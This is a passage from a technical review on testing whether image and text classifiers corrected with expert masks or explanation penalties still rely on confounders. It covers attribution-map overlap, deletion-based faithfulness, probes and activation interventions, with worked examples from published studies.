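Guiding the maps towards the corners did not raise the validation loss, so a map can move to a meaningless place without obviously harming the predictions. But it made the maps less faithful, whereas guiding them towards the physical targets made them more faithful and lowered the loss. The maps also matched the corner targets less closely than the physical ones, which suggests that the evidence the network actually uses limits how far training can move a map.

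The results for new data are less consistent. The target with the sharp edge gave the highest reliability and the one with the fading edge the lowest, although both came from the same theory. Reliability also doesn't measure whether the marked region is in the right place. The theory describes stress relative to the crack tip, so the target maps indicate roughly where the tip is. Part of the benefit may come from this extra information about the answer.

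Talies and colleagues acknowledge that few tasks have theories that can supply such targets, and no formula predicts where on a leaf an early infection should appear.

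## How to test whether the mechanism changed

Two studies tested whether trained networks with cleaner explanation maps also predict better, and found only a weak link on realistic data. Their results help in choosing tests for a revised network. Most of these tests compare inputs with outputs, so they measure what the network relies on. A claim about the mechanism also needs tests on the network's internal activations.

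### Crosses and radiographs

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, started from the common assumption among researchers that a network generalises badly because it uses the wrong part of the image, and that attribution maps reveal this. They used masks to push networks towards using the right part, then checked whether the maps and the predictions improved together.

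Their first dataset had 500 training pictures, each containing one or two small crosses, and the network had to tell how many there were. Pictures with one cross also had a box in the bottom left corner, and pictures with two had it in the bottom right. The team switched the corners in the test pictures.

The other two tasks used chest radiographs. In one, the network had to detect an enlarged heart. About 90% of the training patients with the condition came from one collection of images, and about 90% of the healthy ones came from another. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. In the other, the network had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the positive training images showed the patient from the same direction (front or back). The masks were boxes around the signs of disease. The test images for both tasks had the opposite pattern.

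The team compared five ways of using the masks. One was RRR, and another, GradMask, penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask. A third simply trains on pictures with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. The team's own method, activation difference (ActDiff), gives the network both the full picture $x$ and a shuffled copy $x_{\text{masked}}$, and penalises any difference between the activations $o$ that they produce in a late layer:

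$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\big\|o(x_{\text{masked}})-o(x)\big\|_2 .$$

If this penalty is zero, shuffling the background changes nothing from that layer onwards. ActDiff therefore acts on part of the mechanism, whereas RRR acts on an explanation. The fifth method, which has a similar aim, trains a second network to tell from the activations whether a picture was shuffled, and trains the classifier to prevent this.

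The team measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one. To measure the maps, they selected as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the mask contained, then divided the area shared by the selection and the mask by the total area the two covered.

On the crosses, the uncorrected network had an AUC of 0 because it followed the box. ActDiff, the adversarial method and shuffled training all taught the network to count crosses. RRR and GradMask stopped it from following the box, but their training was unstable and never reached the best performance. Higher overlap went with higher AUC except under shuffled training, where the network counted correctly although its maps still marked the box.

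The radiographs gave a different result. The table shows averages over ten runs, with the overlap calculated from integrated gradients.

| Training method | Enlarged heart, AUC | Enlarged heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled backgrounds | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
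| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff improved the AUC most but had the worst overlap. On enlarged hearts, ActDiff and GradMask improved both measures, but shuffled training gave the best predictions with much less overlap. Across all runs, the team found no positive relationship between overlap and AUC on either task, and now doubts that attribution maps can diagnose poor generalisation.

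The study is stronger evidence against overlap as a measure than against the explainers. The direction of the X-ray beam changes the whole image, including the lungs, so a network can use this confounder while its map stays inside the box. Viviano and colleagues also point out that a filter learned from pixels inside the mask can respond to similar patterns outside it. They tested only small samples with large, deliberate shifts, and they ask for tests in other settings before anyone draws strong conclusions.

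### Clothes on photographs

Dembinsky and colleagues measured the network's behaviour and its explanations separately. They pasted pictures of clothing onto small colour photographs and added one of three confounders: a coloured square in the top left corner, a particular kind of background, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The confounder matched the type of clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training pictures. They used a convolutional ResNet trained from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer.

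The four training objectives from VisFIS were tested, each added to the ordinary loss with a weight $\lambda$. In these objectives, $E$ is the mask of the clothing, $\xi$ is the input-gradient map scaled to sum to 1, $x_e$ is the clothing on a uniform background, and $x_u$ is the picture with a disc covering the clothing.

| Objective | Added loss | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | $\mathrm{CrossEntropy}(f(x_e),y)$ | Correct answers from the clothing alone |
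| Uncertainty | $\mathrm{KL}(f(x_u),\text{uniform})$ | Undecided answers without the clothing |
| Invariance | $\lVert \xi\odot(1-E)\rVert_1$ | No attribution outside the clothing |
| Alignment | $1-\cos(\xi,E)$ | A map shaped like the clothing |

The first two objectives change the training pictures, and the last two constrain the map. The team then measured accuracy when the confounder no longer matched the label, reliance on the clothing compared with the confounder, plausibility (the share of attribution that falls on the clothing), and faithfulness.

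Sufficiency changed behaviour the most and produced average accuracy gains of up to 4.8 points. It worked best when the confounder was strong and separate from the clothing, as with the square and many of the backgrounds. In these cases the network also relied more on the clothing. Sufficiency helped less with the colour cast, which remains when the clothing is cut out. Uncertainty rarely helped.

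Invariance and alignment shifted up to 14 points of attribution onto the clothing on average, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points. That gain is a best case, because the team chose $\lambda$ for each objective by its accuracy on the test set with random confounders. The pattern was the same for the transformer, but it was more accurate to begin with and had less room to improve.

These results qualify an earlier claim by Ying and colleagues, who developed VisFIS, that human masks improve accuracy by making faithful explanations more plausible. They had analysed 4 million answers from visual question answering networks. When an explanation was highly faithful, the answer was correct about 90% of the time if the explanation was also highly plausible, and about 12.5% of the time if it was very implausible. When explanations were unfaithful, plausibility made almost no difference to accuracy.

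Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis was correlational, and average plausibility did not rise and fall with accuracy in their experiment. Combining all four objectives improved accuracy under changed answer patterns but lowered the rank correlation between the networks' importance scores and the human ones from 0.29 to 0.23. Alignment was the most effective single objective in that experiment, adding 4.8 points compared with 4.1 for sufficiency. Dembinsky's team found sufficiency clearly better than alignment, and their combined version did not reliably keep the gains of the single objectives. The two teams used very different tasks, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere.

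Dembinsky and colleagues list several limits of their study. Planted confounders are simpler than natural ones, they used only input gradients to guide training, and they did not tune the four weights of the combined version together. They suggest training networks towards deliberately meaningless masks to see how far a network's maps can differ from its behaviour, much as Talies and colleagues did with the corners of their images.

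### How faithfulness can fall while behaviour improves

Dembinsky's team measured faithfulness by deletion. They removed parts of a picture in $n$ steps, once starting with the parts that the map ranked highest and once starting with the lowest. Let $M_i$ be 1 if the network still gives its original answer after step $i$ of the first sequence and 0 otherwise, and let $L_i$ be the same for the second. The score is

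$$\mathrm{DDS}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i-M_i)\Big(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\Big)^3 .$$

A faithful map scores high because deleting its top-ranked parts changes the answer quickly, while deleting its bottom-ranked parts does not. The cubed factor gives most of the weight to the early steps.

An invented example with four parts (a coat, a coloured square and two pieces of background) shows how the score can fall. The weights of the four steps are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02. The original network uses only the square, while the revised network answers "coat" if either the coat or the square is present.

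| Network | Order of importance in the map | $M$ | $L$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Square, then the rest | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1.55 |
| Revised | Coat, background, square | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Revised | Coat, square, background | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.55 |

The revised network behaves better because it can now recognise a coat without the square. But if training has moved its map completely off the square, as in the second row, the map omits evidence that can still determine the answer. The map in the third row is a more faithful but less plausible explanation of the same network. Even this map scores lower than the original network's, because the revised network can rely on either of two pieces of evidence, so deleting one doesn't change its answer.

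Something similar happened when the square matched the label in 95% of the training pictures and the team combined all four objectives. The ResNet became more accurate on pictures with random squares and relied more on the clothing, and its maps marked the clothing more, but its deletion scores fell. Dembinsky and colleagues think that training changed the maps more than it changed the network's behaviour.

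This cannot fully explain the results for sufficiency, which does not constrain maps. When backgrounds matched the label 95% of the time, sufficiency improved accuracy and reliance, but the deletion score fell for all six explainers. Redundant evidence may be part of the reason. The uniform colour that replaced the deleted parts is a less likely cause, since the team reached similar conclusions when they added noise to the parts instead.

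### Testing a revised network from the outside

The most direct test, and the one to run first, is to change the confounder alone and compare the network's outputs. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a version for text classifiers. For each text $x$ that contains a suspicious feature, the program creates a copy $x'$ without it, and a separate language model confirms that the meaning has stayed the same. It then calculates the change in the probability of the label $y$ that the feature goes with,

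$$\Delta p=p(y\mid x')-p(y\mid x),$$

and counts the feature as used if the average fall exceeds a threshold and is statistically significant.

A test after a revision aims to show that there is no effect. A non-significant result is not enough to show this, because a small test can miss a large effect. The whole confidence interval for the average change should lie within a range that the expert considers harmless. Individual changes matter too, because rises and falls can cancel out in the average. For images, swapping in a real alternative is better than filling the space with a constant, which made the sugar beet background test hard to interpret. A similar edit elsewhere in the image shows how much of the effect comes from editing itself.

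This test covers only the changes that someone tries. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) tested an image classifier's "ox" score on generated pictures without an ox. The score easily separated real ox pictures from pictures of an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart alone, with an AUC above 0.98. When all three appeared together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. Testing confounders only one at a time can therefore underestimate their effect.

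The next step is to compare accuracy on the relevant part alone with accuracy on the confounder alone. Dembinsky and colleagues call the difference foreground preference:

$$\Phi=A_{\text{foreground}}-A_{\text{shortcut}} .$$

Here is an invented example for leaf discs with two equally common classes, where guessing gives 50%.

| Network | Leaf only | Agar only | Foreground preference |
|---|---|---|---|
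| Original | 60% | 95% | −35 |
| Revised, version A | 85% | 60% | +25 |
| Revised, version B | 75% | 50% | +25 |

Both revisions have the same foreground preference, but version A can still get some information from the agar, while version B gets less information from the leaf than A does. Reports should therefore give both accuracies as well as the difference. Even 50% accuracy on agar alone does not prove that the network makes no use of agar, because agar could still change how it weighs the evidence on a leaf. These cut-up pictures also differ from any the network will process in practice. In Ying's experiments, accuracy on the relevant regions alone had a correlation of only 0.33 with accuracy under changed answer patterns, compared with 0.86 for ordinary accuracy.

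The third test is to check the network's explanations, using explainers that played no part in training. After a gradient penalty, these should be occlusion, LIME or SHAP rather than another gradient map. A map that still marks the confounder is a reason to repeat the first test with larger or different changes, but it doesn't prove that the network uses a shortcut, as the network that counted crosses correctly shows. A map that no longer marks the confounder is even weaker evidence that the shortcut is gone, for the theoretical reasons given earlier.

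A deletion test then shows whether the maps from the previous step rank the parts of the picture by how much they affect the output. This helps to decide how far to trust the maps. The test can't show whether the network uses the right evidence, because a network that relies entirely on a coloured square can have a very faithful map that marks the square.

The last step is to test the network on data from a new source, such as another hospital, greenhouse or camera. This test comes closest to how people will use the network, and it can expose confounders nobody has thought of. However, accuracy may hold up only because the new source shares the confounder, or fall only because the new images are harder. Comparing the result with that of a network trained on wrong masks helps show whether the expert's feedback caused any improvement.

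As in the earlier linear example, choosing the penalty's strength also requires data in which the confounder no longer matches the label. Viviano's team repeated their radiograph experiments with validation data in which the confounder matched the label as it did in training, and set every penalty to 1. On pneumonia, ActDiff had an AUC of 0.83 in validation but 0.33 on the test set. Its test AUC had been 0.68 when the strength was chosen on shifted data. The data used for this choice cannot also serve as the final test, so a careful study needs two new sources, or at least two separate samples from one.

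### Why a probe is not enough

None of these steps shows how the network represents the confounder internally. Researchers often study this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a feature from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations encode the feature. But because the probe has its own weights, it may use information that the network's later layers don't use.

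In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the difference with BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. They trained probes for several grammatical properties. They removed each property by training a linear probe, deleting the directions it used, and repeating both steps until a new probe did no better than guessing the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

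| | Part of speech | Start of a phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| Accuracy of always guessing the most common answer | 31.8% | 59.3% |
| Word prediction, unaltered | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| Word prediction, property removed | 61.9% | 94.2% |
| Word prediction, random directions removed | 89.7% | 93.8% |

The probes could decode both properties, but BERT's final step needed only the part of speech. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of removing the property. In another control, the team gave the part of speech back to the model as an extra input and retrained its final step. Accuracy rose to 97.3%, so the information lost in the deletion was mostly the part of speech.

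Interventions like this have three weaknesses. First, they can remove too much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the repeated deletion with two more precise methods. In two of three cases, deleting random directions harmed the main task more than the repeated deletion did, so the repeated deletion's effect is hard to attribute to the property. Deleting random directions did not do more harm than either of the other two methods.

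They can also remove too little. Suppose that the confounder $c$ is 1 or −1, that $u$ is 1 or −1 at random, and that two neurons have the activations $u$ and $cu$. Both neurons average zero for either value of $c$, so a linear probe cannot detect $c$ and a method that equalises averages removes nothing. But a later layer can still calculate the product of the two activations, which is $u\cdot cu=c$.

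Finally, an intervention can have its intended effect through a mechanism the network does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns that changing an internal feature may alter the output even if the explanation of how the network normally works is wrong. For instance, forcing a neuron to a value it never takes on real images might change a diagnosis without revealing how the network makes one.

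A gentler intervention uses only values that occur on real images. Let $z$ be an image's activations, $\tilde z$ those of an image with a different confounder, and $v$ the confounder's direction, scaled to length 1. Replacing $z$ with

$$z_{\text{swap}}=z-(z\cdot v)\,v+(\tilde z\cdot v)\,v$$

exchanges only the part along $v$. If the output changes, it depends on that part. If it does not, the network may still use the confounder along another direction or in another layer.

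### What researchers have found inside revised networks

Few studies have looked inside networks after a correction. None of those described below takes a network revised with an expert's image masks, removes the confounder from its activations, and measures whether its output changes.

The most thorough test is by Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained image classifiers on 2,066 pictures in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. They used 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds, to estimate the background's direction in a late layer. They then penalised the network's response along that direction, much as RR-ClArC does. They tested whether the network relied on the background by showing it each test bird on both backgrounds, and used probes to test whether it encoded the background.

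Accuracy on the worst group of birds rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the penalty. With a penalty on the gradient along the direction, the original direction still identified the background almost perfectly, so the network had largely stopped relying on the background but still encoded it. With some of the more accurate penalties, even a new, more flexible probe could not identify the background, so the network had apparently stopped encoding it in that layer.

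This difference comes from the penalties' formulas. For a class score $s$, the first penalty is $(\nabla s\cdot v)^2$, which training can reduce by making the score less sensitive to changes along $v$. One of the other penalties is $(\nabla s\cdot v)^2(z\cdot v)^2$, which training can reduce in the same way or by shrinking the activations along $v$ toward zero. Two penalties with similar effects on the predictions can therefore change the mechanism differently.

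The study also found that when the team kept penalising the original direction, the earlier layers began to encode the confounder, the background, along a new one. Recalculating the direction every 50 training steps tracked this change and raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%. In a separate test, the team used the LEACE method to remove the background from a middle layer. A newly trained linear probe then did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could read the background again. Anyone who checked only the middle layer with a linear probe would have wrongly concluded that the background was gone.

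In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found that correcting a language model can even make a confounder easier to detect inside it. They studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Such models tend to answer "yes" when the second sentence reuses words from the first, even for pairs like "The doctor thanked the nurse" and "The nurse thanked the doctor". The corrections gave less weight to training examples that a simple, biased model could already solve. With one of them, accuracy on misleading pairs rose from 38.9% to 75.3%, but a probe's accuracy at detecting the shared words also rose, from 88.8% to 93.6%.

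In six of the seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, the shortcut was easier to detect in models that had been corrected more successfully, although each correlation came from only six to eight models. One possible reason is that a model has to identify misleading overlap to discount it. Mendelson and Belinkov did not remove the shortcut information to see whether the corrected models used it, and the corrections did not involve explanations.

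*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) comes closer to testing whether a corrected network still uses an artifact. The researchers corrected skin lesion classifiers with RR-ClArC, inserted a timestamp into test images, and recorded the direction in which it moved each image's activations. They then calculated whether the class score would rise or fall along that direction. Their measure is 0 if rises and falls are equally common and 0.5 if the score moves the same way for every image. For an EfficientNet, the best correction raised accuracy on images with the timestamp from 55% to 61%, but the measure only fell from 0.39 to 0.38. The class score therefore still responded to the timestamp's direction almost as consistently as before. The measure does not show how much the score would rise or fall.

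Switching off an internal feature tests more directly whether the network uses it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) did this in uncorrected networks for seven image classes with known shortcuts. Switching off one suspicious feature, found by analysing a single image, reduced reliance on the shortcut with little loss of accuracy. Running the same test before and after a revision would show whether the network had stopped using that feature.

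For the sugar beet network, such tests would need new images, because the existing ones do not separate the agar from the disease. If the team photographed the same discs on both kinds of agar, they could train a probe to tell the agars apart, swap the part of the activations that encodes the agar between two images of the same disc, and see whether the diagnosis changes.
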